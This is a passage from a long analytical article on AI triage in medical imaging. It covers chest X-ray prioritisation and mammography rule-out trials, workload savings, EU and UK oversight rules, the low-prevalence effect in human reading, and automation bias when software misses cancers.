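In LungIMPACT, the NHS chest X-ray trial, Woznitza and colleagues switched the prioritisation on and off at random by day. With prioritisation on, the median time from X-ray to report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers advise against using prioritisation for chest X-rays requested by family doctors.

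The saving of 13 hours was about 1% of the wait for a scan. Speeding up the first step is useful only if the next step can start sooner as well, and Woznitza and colleagues suspect that hospitals lacked the capacity to report films immediately and arrange the next tests. An earlier study by members of the same team is consistent with this. Radiographers reported the X-ray at once and sent patients with suspicious films straight to a same-day CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

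The trial found no sign that reordering delayed the slowest reports. A quarter of films waited more than 93 hours with prioritisation on and more than 99 hours with it off, although these figures cover all films, not only the negatives. In a service with a growing backlog, new flagged items could keep going ahead of old negatives, and some negatives might never be read. The service would then have adopted rule-out without deciding to. A maximum waiting time for every negative would prevent this.

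### Leaving the negatives unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, applied two reading strategies to the same 31,301 women (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening*). One was standard double reading without AI. In the other, examinations the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Using the same women for both let the researchers see which cancers each strategy found.

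The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI and again treated scores 1 to 7 as low risk. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, 19,917 examinations fell into the low-risk group and 11,384 went to the radiologists. Readings fell by 63.6%, and cancers detected rose from 198 to 228 (from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women).

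Recalls rose too, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. This relative increase of 14.8% exceeded the 5% the researchers had allowed, so the strategy failed its non-inferiority test on recall. (Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reports that it passed.) By the published percentages, about 220 more women were called back, of whom 30 had cancer.

The AI strategy detected more cancers overall, finding 54 that double reading missed, but it missed 24 that double reading found. Only 11 of those 24 were in the unread pile. Radiologists using the AI strategy had read the examinations for the other 13 and decided against recall.

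Eleven cancers among 19,917 unread examinations is a false omission rate of 0.55 per 1,000, or one in about 1,800. The rate of known cancers among all participants was about 15 times higher, at 8.1 per 1,000. But the false omission rate is a lower bound, because the 11 cancers are known only from the standard strategy, in which two people read the same examinations, and human readers miss cancers too. If they found 74% of the cancers there, which was the sensitivity of double reading in MASAI, the true number would be about 15. They probably found a smaller share, since most of the 11 were subtle and any they missed would have been subtler still.

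Later diagnoses in the trial cannot show which strategy is safer. A woman was recalled if either strategy picked her out, so both strategies had missed every interval cancer. A service using the AI strategy alone would also miss the 11 cancers, some of which would become interval cancers. It would not know about them at the time because no second group of readers would be checking the same cases.

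Nine of the 11 cancers were in examinations by tomosynthesis, which builds up an image of the breast from thin X-ray slices. The published percentages work out to about one known cancer in the unread pile per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations, and 0.2 per 1,000 ordinary mammograms. Tomosynthesis also showed no clear gain in detection to offset the loss. The numbers are small, but an earlier simulation from Malmö, which used the same software and also tomosynthesis, gives some support. In that simulation, clearing about half of the examinations without a person reading them reduced detection from 8.6 to 8.2 per 1,000. A service that uses both techniques would do well to decide separately for each which negatives a person reads.

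Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies, including the Malmö study, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. When they pooled the triage studies, they found the same detection as with conventional reading and 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. The pooled result cannot show whether it is safe to leave negatives unread, because it combines studies in which nobody reads the low-risk examinations with MASAI, in which one person does. Some of the studies also let the software recall women by itself, which can make up for cancers missed in the unread examinations. Only two of the 13 studies were prospective.

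### What another reading would find

The 30 additional cancers in AITIC came from the third of examinations that radiologists read with the software's help. Leaving the rest unread saved time but could not find cancers. A service could therefore keep the AI-supported double reading and have one person read the low-risk examinations. In AITIC, this would have required 19,917 more readings, roughly halving the saving, and found at most the 11 known cancers.

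The workload from that choice can be measured as readings per cancer. The table gives this figure for AITIC and for the extra review in GEMINI, in which a panel of two or three people looked at each examination.

| What people read | Cancers found | Readings per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AITIC: everything, twice, without AI | 198 | 316 |
| AITIC: the higher-risk third, twice, with AI | 228 | 100 |
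| AITIC: the low-risk pile, once (hypothetical) | 11 at most | 1,811 or more |
| GEMINI: examinations that the software flagged and two readers had cleared | 11 | 245 to 367 |

The studies differ in their software, their patients and how often women attend, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the gap between the last two rows is large. A service with few spare readings would probably find more cancers by reviewing cases where the software and the readers disagreed than by reading the software's low-risk pile. It would still need to read some of the low-risk pile to estimate how many cancers are in it.

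The calculation is different in a hospital. At the miss rate in the NHS silent trial, a single reading of each chest X-ray that the software called normal would take about 400 readings per clinically significant miss, close to the number the Spanish programme already needed to find a cancer by double reading. Anyone who thinks double reading of mammograms is worth the effort would have trouble arguing that those chest X-rays should go unread. The AITIC result supports rule-out in a screening population where about 8 women in 1,000 have a known cancer, but it provides little evidence about places where almost half of the items contain a finding.

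### Fewer readings and less time

The same software version reduced the number of readings by 44% in MASAI, in Sweden, and by 64% in AITIC, in Spain, mainly because one person read each low-risk examination in MASAI and nobody did in AITIC. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* therefore treats the saving as "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". The staff time saved is harder to predict, because readings differ in length and make up only part of a radiologist's work.

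*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates the saving for the Norwegian screening programme. In 2024, the programme's radiologists read 247,122 examinations twice each. At one minute per reading, this took 6.5 person-years, out of 70.7 full-time positions at the country's 16 breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with software would halve the reading time but reduce the radiologists' total workload by only 4.5%, because they spend most of their time on other work, including seeing women with symptoms.

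Even within screening, initial readings accounted for only 42% of the radiologists' time:

| Norwegian screening, 2024 | Assumed time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Initial readings | 1 minute for each of two readers | 6.5 |
| Consensus meetings, for 7.2% of examinations | 5 minutes for each of 2.5 readers on average | 2.9 |
| Assessing recalled women, 3.2% of the total | 60 minutes for one radiologist | 6.3 |

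One recall takes as long as 60 readings, so a small rise in recalls can cancel a large saving in reading time. Hovda and colleagues calculate that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more time than removing a reader saves. On their assumptions, the added recall time would equal the reading time saved at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

By the same calculation, AITIC's 63.6% cut in readings would save about 4.2 person-years in Norway, and its 14.8% rise in recalls would add back about 0.9. If consensus meetings stayed the same, the net saving of about 3.2 person-years would be a fifth of the time spent on screening but less than 5% of the radiologists' total work, so the number of radiologists needed would fall by far less than 64%.

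Even that estimate may be generous, because it assumes that every reading takes equally long. The median reading in Norway took 25 seconds and the mean 41, so a minority of examinations took much longer than the rest. The examinations that software clears are probably among the quickest to read. Disagreements also take time to settle. In GEMINI, the workflow that combined "triage negatives" with the extra review saved 31% of readings if one person settled each disputed case, but only 19% if three did. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader in NHS breast screening, reading time fell by 32%, well short of half.

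Staff also need time to test and maintain the software and to check its negatives. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers rather than saving time. But their figures are for Norwegian breast centres, and a department that spends most of its day on routine films could save a larger share of its time. Before choosing a reading rule, a service can measure how long its own staff spend on negatives, disagreements and follow-up.

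### Who may leave a negative unread

Vara's certification shows that EU rules on medical devices can permit software to report normal mammograms without a radiologist. The certificate allows Vara to sell the software for that use but does not settle how a hospital must supervise it, which is the subject of Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, a group that includes most software for diagnosing disease from images. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

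- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system in a given case
- stop it

Nothing in that list requires a person to read every output. The Act does explicitly require individual checks for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where in general nobody may act on a match until at least two people have confirmed it. A hospital could therefore argue that it meets Article 14 by supervising the system as a whole, without having someone read each negative. But it could hardly claim to notice unexpected behaviour if nobody read any of them.

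Hovda and colleagues take the stricter view that European guidelines on double reading and the Act currently allow AI to replace at most one of two readers. They add that "oversight" still needs defining, and that its definition might eventually permit AI-only reading of low-risk mammograms. Allegretto reports that the researchers in Córdoba also called for more work on the legal issues of excluding examinations from human reading.

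Hospitals have some time before the duty applies. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

In the UK, radiation law is as much an obstacle to leaving negatives unread as device law. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to ensure that somebody records a clinical evaluation of each medical X-ray, and they do not mention AI. A hospital that plans to leave negatives unread has to establish who would be responsible for that evaluation, and should get an answer from its regulator before it starts.

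American rules differ by type of examination. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives its result without a clinician interpreting the image. If the result is negative, the advice is to retest in 12 months. For mammograms, federal quality standards require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images, so they do not appear to allow a report made without a physician.

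## Reading for findings that are rare

A person who checks negatives reads items that are almost all normal. People miss a larger share of findings when findings are rare, even if each one is just as visible. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A machine's label can make the effect worse, but it also occurs without one.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked untrained volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, even though they could look at each image for as long as they liked. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

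### Radiologists and airport screeners

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to routine breast screening at an urban hospital over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory. Half of the mammograms in this set showed cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

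The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though chance could explain that difference. Of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would, if anything, try harder with patients they believed to be real. But the difference in consequences alone could make radiologists readier to report a cancer in the laboratory, where a false alarm doesn't mean calling a healthy woman back for tests. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* suggests that low prevalence may cause perhaps half of the errors in screening, but that figure is best treated as a guess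 until somebody separates the effect of prevalence from the effects of these other differences. An experiment to do that is hard to arrange, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and few would read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that newly trained security officers also missed more threats when threats were rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report that security professionals missed fake identity cards that rarely appeared.

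### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

Signal detection theory explains how a reader can miss more findings without becoming any worse at telling normal from abnormal. Suppose each item gives the reader an impression of some strength. Items without a finding give impressions that vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Items with a finding give stronger impressions on average, with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reader's discriminability, written *d′*. (Psychologists often call it sensitivity, which has a different meaning here.)

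The reader reports a finding when the impression exceeds some cut-off. The criterion, written *c*, is the distance of that cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages, and a higher value means a stricter reader. Both can be calculated from the share of findings reported, *H*, and the share of normal items wrongly reported, *F*, where *z* converts a share into standard deviations of the normal distribution:

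*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

In this example, a reader with a *d′* of 2.5 moves the cut-off from 1.0 to 2.0. The counts assume 10,000 items, 1% of which contain a finding.

| | Cut-off at 1.0 | Cut-off at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability, *d′* | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Share of findings missed | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Share of normal items wrongly reported | 15.9% | 2.3% |
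| Misses among 100 findings | 7 | 31 |
| False alarms among 9,900 normal items | 1,571 | 225 |

The change in criterion alone raises misses from about 7% to about 31%, close to the rise that Wolfe and colleagues measured in 2005. It also prevents about 56 false alarms for each additional miss. If half of the items contained a finding, the additional misses would outnumber the false alarms prevented.

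A reader who wants to make as few errors as possible should therefore become stricter as findings become rarer. At 1% prevalence, the reader in the example would make the fewest errors in total with a cut-off of about 3.1, but would miss 72% of findings. If one miss were as bad as 99 false alarms, the best cut-off would be the midpoint, 1.25, and the reader would miss about 11%. People who screen for cancer or weapons want something closer to the second cut-off, but their habits may have formed in situations where the first served them better.

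Readers also have to decide when to stop looking. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe a model with two thresholds. One is the amount of evidence a reader needs to call something a finding, which corresponds to the criterion above. The other is the quitting threshold, which is how much a reader searches before reporting that nothing is there. When findings are rare, the reader demands more evidence and stops sooner.

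Eye tracking can separate these misses into two kinds. In one letter-search experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students missed 32% of rare target letters. They never looked at about 18% of the targets, and they looked directly at another 14% or so but still answered that no target was there. Telling readers to be less strict would do little to prevent the first kind of miss.

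A change of criterion alone does not neatly explain the breast radiologists' results. Their pooled rates give a *d′* of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. With *d′* fixed at the laboratory value, a criterion strict enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses only from 12% to 17%. Stopping the search sooner might account for some of the additional misses, and so might chance. The clinic's false-alarm rate is based on only 50 normal mammograms, with 10 false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 11%. At that rate, the change of criterion alone could produce 29% misses.

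### The combined evidence

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with one of about 50%. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, measured in standard deviations of the participants' scores, so the figures are on a different scale from the cut-offs in the example.

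At low prevalence the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Discriminability differed by only 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), so the data are compatible with no change. Caruso and colleagues expect 95% of future studies to find a criterion between 0.10 and 3.50 standard deviations stricter, so the direction is fairly predictable but the size varies widely between tasks.

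They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, or between tasks with and without time limits. This does not prove that experience makes no difference, but together with the studies of radiologists and screeners, it gives a manager little reason to assume that experienced staff are immune to the problem. There is also little reason to expect that removing a deadline will solve it.

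The average may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a likelier explanation. Fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, though many real piles of negatives are.

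### Readers who get no feedback

In many of these experiments, the computer told participants after each answer whether they were right. The criterion changed more in those experiments than in ones without feedback, by 0.97 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Summary feedback at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six comparisons came from one publication.

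In some tasks, low prevalence makes people stricter only when they receive feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe this result in experiments on matching unfamiliar faces, spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, the last with both experts and novices. The effect can reverse when people classify single items along a continuous scale. As one category becomes rarer, they begin to include items that they would previously have left out, a pattern known as prevalence-induced concept change. In the search tasks, withholding feedback removed the added strictness but did not reliably produce this reversal.

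Auditors of negatives rarely get feedback, because few misses are ever discovered. Laboratory experiments that give feedback after every answer therefore probably overstate the effect on auditors. But auditors may still be at risk. If the overall average of 1.80 combines experiments with and without feedback, and feedback adds 0.97, the average without feedback should still be at least 0.8. The radiologists in the clinic, who get only partial feedback at best, missed 30% of the inserted cancers.

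Over time, an auditor could therefore become too strict about what counts as a finding and report too few misses, or too lenient and report trivial ones, which makes the system look worse than it is. The risk of leniency is greatest where the definition leaves room for judgement, as "clinically significant" does. Auditors could re-read a written definition at intervals and reclassify a set of reference examples, which would help show whether their standard has moved.

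Auditors' judgements also depend on how rare they expect findings to be. Caruso and colleagues attribute much of the effect of feedback to what it teaches people about how rare targets are, but expectations can also come from elsewhere. A supervisor who introduces the pile as "the ones that are nearly all fine" may make auditors stricter about what counts as a finding before they have read anything.

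### How triage changes prevalence

When software removes normal items, the prevalence of findings in the remaining pile rises, but often not by much. If 100,000 items contain 400 findings, the prevalence is 0.4%. If the software clears half of the items without missing a finding, the other half contains all 400, so the prevalence doubles to 0.8%. Any miss makes the increase smaller. In general, if the software clears a share *s* of the items, prevalence in the rest can rise from *p* to at most *p*/(1 − *s*). For prevalence to reach 10% in this example, the software would have to clear 96% of the items without missing a finding.

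Findings are much rarer among the items the software clears than among all the items. If its sensitivity is 95%, the 50,000 cleared items contain 20 findings, so a person reading them will see an average of one per 2,500 items, a tenth of the original rate. In the AITIC trial, known cancers were about 38 times as common in the examinations that went to radiologists as in those left unread.

Caruso and colleagues found that the change in criterion grew by 0.054 standard deviations for each extra percentage point between the two prevalences. If that relationship held at very low prevalence, a rise from 0.4% to 0.8% would change the criterion by only about 0.02 standard deviations. But they studied gaps of 25 to 48 points, so the relationship is a poor guide to differences of less than one point.

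People may be especially likely to miss very rare targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. The researcher Stephen Mitroff says that players seemed to respond to how often each kind of item appeared. If so, findings can be harder to spot than their overall prevalence suggests, because a pile with findings in 0.04% of its items may contain several kinds, each rarer still.

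Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists would find some previously missed cancers if they had fewer mammograms to read. In their data, ruling out 36% of mammograms would raise cancer prevalence among the rest only from 0.76% to about 1.1%. A change that small may not make readers much less strict about what counts as suspicious, so any improvement would probably have to come from something else.

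### Inserting known cases

One remedy is to insert probes, which are items with a known finding, among the real items. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments with students who searched for letters. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the real displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets, with no increase in false alarms, when the researchers scattered 50 probes among 250 real displays and revealed the target after each probe.

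In the second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. The benefit was larger for letters that made up a larger share of the probes. In the third experiment, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with probes. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the probes. They did not inspect more letters before giving up.

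That is a serious limitation for an audit of negatives. An organisation can make probes from misses it already knows about, but it also audits to find kinds of miss it has not thought of. These experiments give no reason to expect that probes would help with those. A varied set of probes should be safer than many copies of one type. Becker and colleagues think that probes from a broad category such as weapons might help people detect other members of it, but nobody has yet shown this.

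The number of probes is another obstacle. The first experiment added one probe for every five real displays, which raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. At that ratio, an auditor with 5,000 negatives would also have to read 1,000 probes. The study does not show whether a few dozen probes would help.

When students in the fourth experiment received no feedback on the probes, the probes still helped, but only with the letter that appeared in most of them. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback anyway, because a reader who misses a probe and is never told gets no sign that targets are more common than they seemed.

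Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which adds a fictitious weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener about it after a correct response. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted it. At the airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to look for visible artefacts and unrealistic combinations in 600 of these images. If screeners can recognise a projected threat by its artefacts, a high score is weak evidence of how well they detect real ones. Anyone who makes probes from old scans or edited documents faces the same problem.

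Inserted cases can also measure how many findings an auditor misses, which calls for a different design.

### Practice, feedback and shorter sessions

Readers can also do a burst of practice in which findings are common and feedback is immediate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven manipulations in a set of earlier experiments that increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues compared a burst of 50 trials with scattered probes. They found similar benefits from both and no increase in false alarms, though their letter task produced few false alarms anyway. Most of this work tested non-experts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* mentions some evidence of a benefit from the study of newly trained airport screeners, but none from radiology.

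Kunar and colleagues tried altering the feedback instead. Untrained volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added. After each block of trials, the researchers told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%, whatever the volunteers' actual scores. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their criterion shifted, with no detectable change in *d′*. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect. False feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses.

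An employer could hardly keep deceiving its staff this way, and auditors who found out would have good reason to distrust later feedback. Telling auditors about their real misses is easier to defend, although these experiments did not test it. Kunar and colleagues also found that volunteers missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. Radiologists already know its importance, so the result may be more useful for auditors who check documents and never see what happens after a miss.

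The case for shorter sessions rests mainly on research into vigilance, the ability to stay attentive over long periods. In the classic experiments, people watched for signals that appeared briefly and then vanished, so a lapse of attention could cause a miss, whereas a scan or document stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in vigilance seen in laboratories may not occur in clinical mammography. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the laboratory readers worked through 100 mammograms in about three hours and still missed fewer cancers than the clinic had. Fatigue may well cause some misses, but shortening sessions does not make findings any less rare.

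Several other obvious remedies have worked poorly in laboratory experiments. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which the effect persisted after researchers made people wait before answering, split the display in two, or showed people which areas they had not yet looked at. Results for having two people search were mixed.

The low-prevalence effect vanished when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. It returned when they then had to decide whether the chosen item really was a target. Auditors of negatives could use this by marking the most suspicious part of each item and scoring how suspicious it is, even when they would call the item normal. A second person could then read the highest-scoring items. If low prevalence mainly makes auditors stricter about what they call a finding, those scores should still contain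 information that a plain "normal" doesn't record. This method would not recover findings that the auditor never looked at, and nobody appears to have tested it on professionals.

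## Reading after the machine has said "normal"

People are more likely to miss a finding when findings are rare, even if they work without a machine. Someone who checks negatives usually also knows that a machine has found nothing, and knowing this can make them miss more, which is a form of automation bias.

Automation bias can lead a reader to report a finding that isn't there because the machine marked it, or to miss a real one because the machine marked nothing. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured the first kind of error. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without software that had marked some harmless variations as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable without the software, but only 23% when they saw its marks. Very experienced readers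 called 63% unremarkable either way.

When the machine has flagged nothing, it can lead a reader to miss a finding but not to accept a false alarm. Any finding among these items is one that the machine missed. A false all-clear is also harder to correct than a false mark, because it leads to no further tests. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a radiologist who, in a busy session, sees that the software has detected nothing, signs the report without a close look, and misses a small tumour.

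### Ten NHS readers and 14 missed cancers

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured how false all-clears affected experienced staff. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial AI software from Lunit, which marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds.

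The researchers deliberately chose cases on which the software was often wrong. Forty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed it in 14 of them. Of the 20 women without cancer, the software had raised a false alarm on 14. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the main results from the full paper, which *Radiology* published in July 2026:

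| Cases | Measure (median of ten readers) | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the software missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% | 0.002 |
| 14 false alarms by the software | Specificity | 21% | 39% | 0.004 |

In other words, a typical reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers alone, but only five or six with the software.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) takes the second row as a sign that radiologists handle false alarms well. They did better with AI than without it, but a specificity of 39% means that they still wanted to recall about six in ten of these healthy women. The improvement may have come from the low scores beside some of the marks. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Readers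 can apparently be partly reassured by a low score even when the software displays a mark.

The readers therefore recalled fewer women in both groups. If they had simply followed the software, they would have recalled more of the healthy women it flagged. Perhaps they were more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which always used AI. In that case they should also have found fewer of the 26 cancers that the software marked, so a comparison with those cancers would help distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the experiment with half of the readers starting with AI could distinguish them more clearly.

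On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. But a drop of 6% is small beside a fall of nearly half in the number of cancers found, so much of the loss may have another cause. A reader can look straight at a tumour and dismiss it because the software has not marked it. (AuntMinnie also reports shorter fixations on the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract reports them for the false alarms.)

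The study was a small pilot with one vendor's software. The software missed 35% of the cancers in the test set, a rate chosen for the experiment. Readers who noticed so many errors may have trusted it less than staff trust a system that is usually right, and the study would then understate the effect. But the readers had little experience with the software and had not had time to learn its weaknesses. Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, worries that people who are used to good performance may fail to notice when an update makes the software worse.

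Taib and colleagues advise vendors to choose thresholds that minimise misses, since readers can dismiss false alarms, but also to avoid adding marks. Readers took 25 seconds over a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more. With any given model these aims conflict, because a lower threshold generally produces more marks.

### Two earlier experiments

Researchers had seen a similar loss with much older software. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, along with marks from the program R2 ImageChecker. The program had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. The readers found 52% of the cancers on average, far fewer than the researchers expected. To check whether the cases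 were just hard, the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine them without the program. This group found significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the program had missed.

Each group read the cases only once, so the order of the rounds cannot explain the result. But the researchers planned the second group after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The two groups had similar qualifications and experience but may have differed in skill.

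The first group also had some reason to trust the program. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed only about three in ten cancers, and the researchers tried to hide that it was now doing worse. The group was in a similar position to staff whose software gets worse without anyone telling them.

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes, is better known but less relevant to negatives. Its 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for describing breast findings, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the share of mammograms that the radiologists categorised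 correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are measured against readings with correct suggestions, not unaided readings, so they include whatever help the correct suggestions gave. A wrong category can also be too high, which is a false alarm, rather than too low. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* says that inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experienced readers, but it is a poor guide to how many findings they miss after an all-clear.

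### How AI support can help overall and still harm the reading of negatives

Other studies have found that AI improves radiologists' reading. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms both with and without AI. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer. With AI, the area under the curve for telling cancers from normal breasts rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either of these two changes could be due to chance.

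Even so, the readers looked at less of each breast with AI (9.5% of its area, compared with 11.1% without) and spent longer looking at the actual lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that a low score "likely reassured radiologists" and helped them move faster through normal cases. This helps when the low score is right, but if the software has missed a cancer, the tumour lies in the part of the breast that gets less attention. The narrowing may depend on how the software displays its results, since *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found a different change in gaze and longer reading times when software drew boxes on the films.

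The Milan radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), contrasts the British result with another study in which AI improved detection, and attributes the difference to the person reading. A difference in the cases can also produce opposite results, even if every reader behaves in the same way. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the software misses, *G* the gain in readers' sensitivity on cancers it marks, and *L* the loss on cancers it misses. Then:

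change in overall sensitivity = (1 − *m*) × *G* − *m* × *L*

For *L*, take the 32 percentage points from the study by Taib and colleagues. *G* has to be assumed. If the software in the Dutch study missed 10% of the cancers, a gain of about 10 points on the rest would produce roughly the 5.5-point rise that the researchers observed. With these values, the formula gives:

| Share of cancers the software misses | Gain on marked cancers | Loss on missed cancers | Net change in sensitivity |
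|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +9.5 points | −1.6 points | +7.9 points |
| 10% | +9.0 | −3.2 | +5.8 |
| 24% | +7.6 | −7.7 | about 0 |
| 35% (as in the British test set) | +6.5 | −11.2 | −4.7 |
| 100% (negatives only) | 0 | −32 | −32 |

The break-even point is *G*/(*G* + *L*), or 24% here. Halving the loss would raise it to 38%, and halving the gain would lower it to 14%. The loss also cannot exceed the share of those cancers that readers would have found unaided, so it will be small where the software misses only tumours that no reader could have seen.

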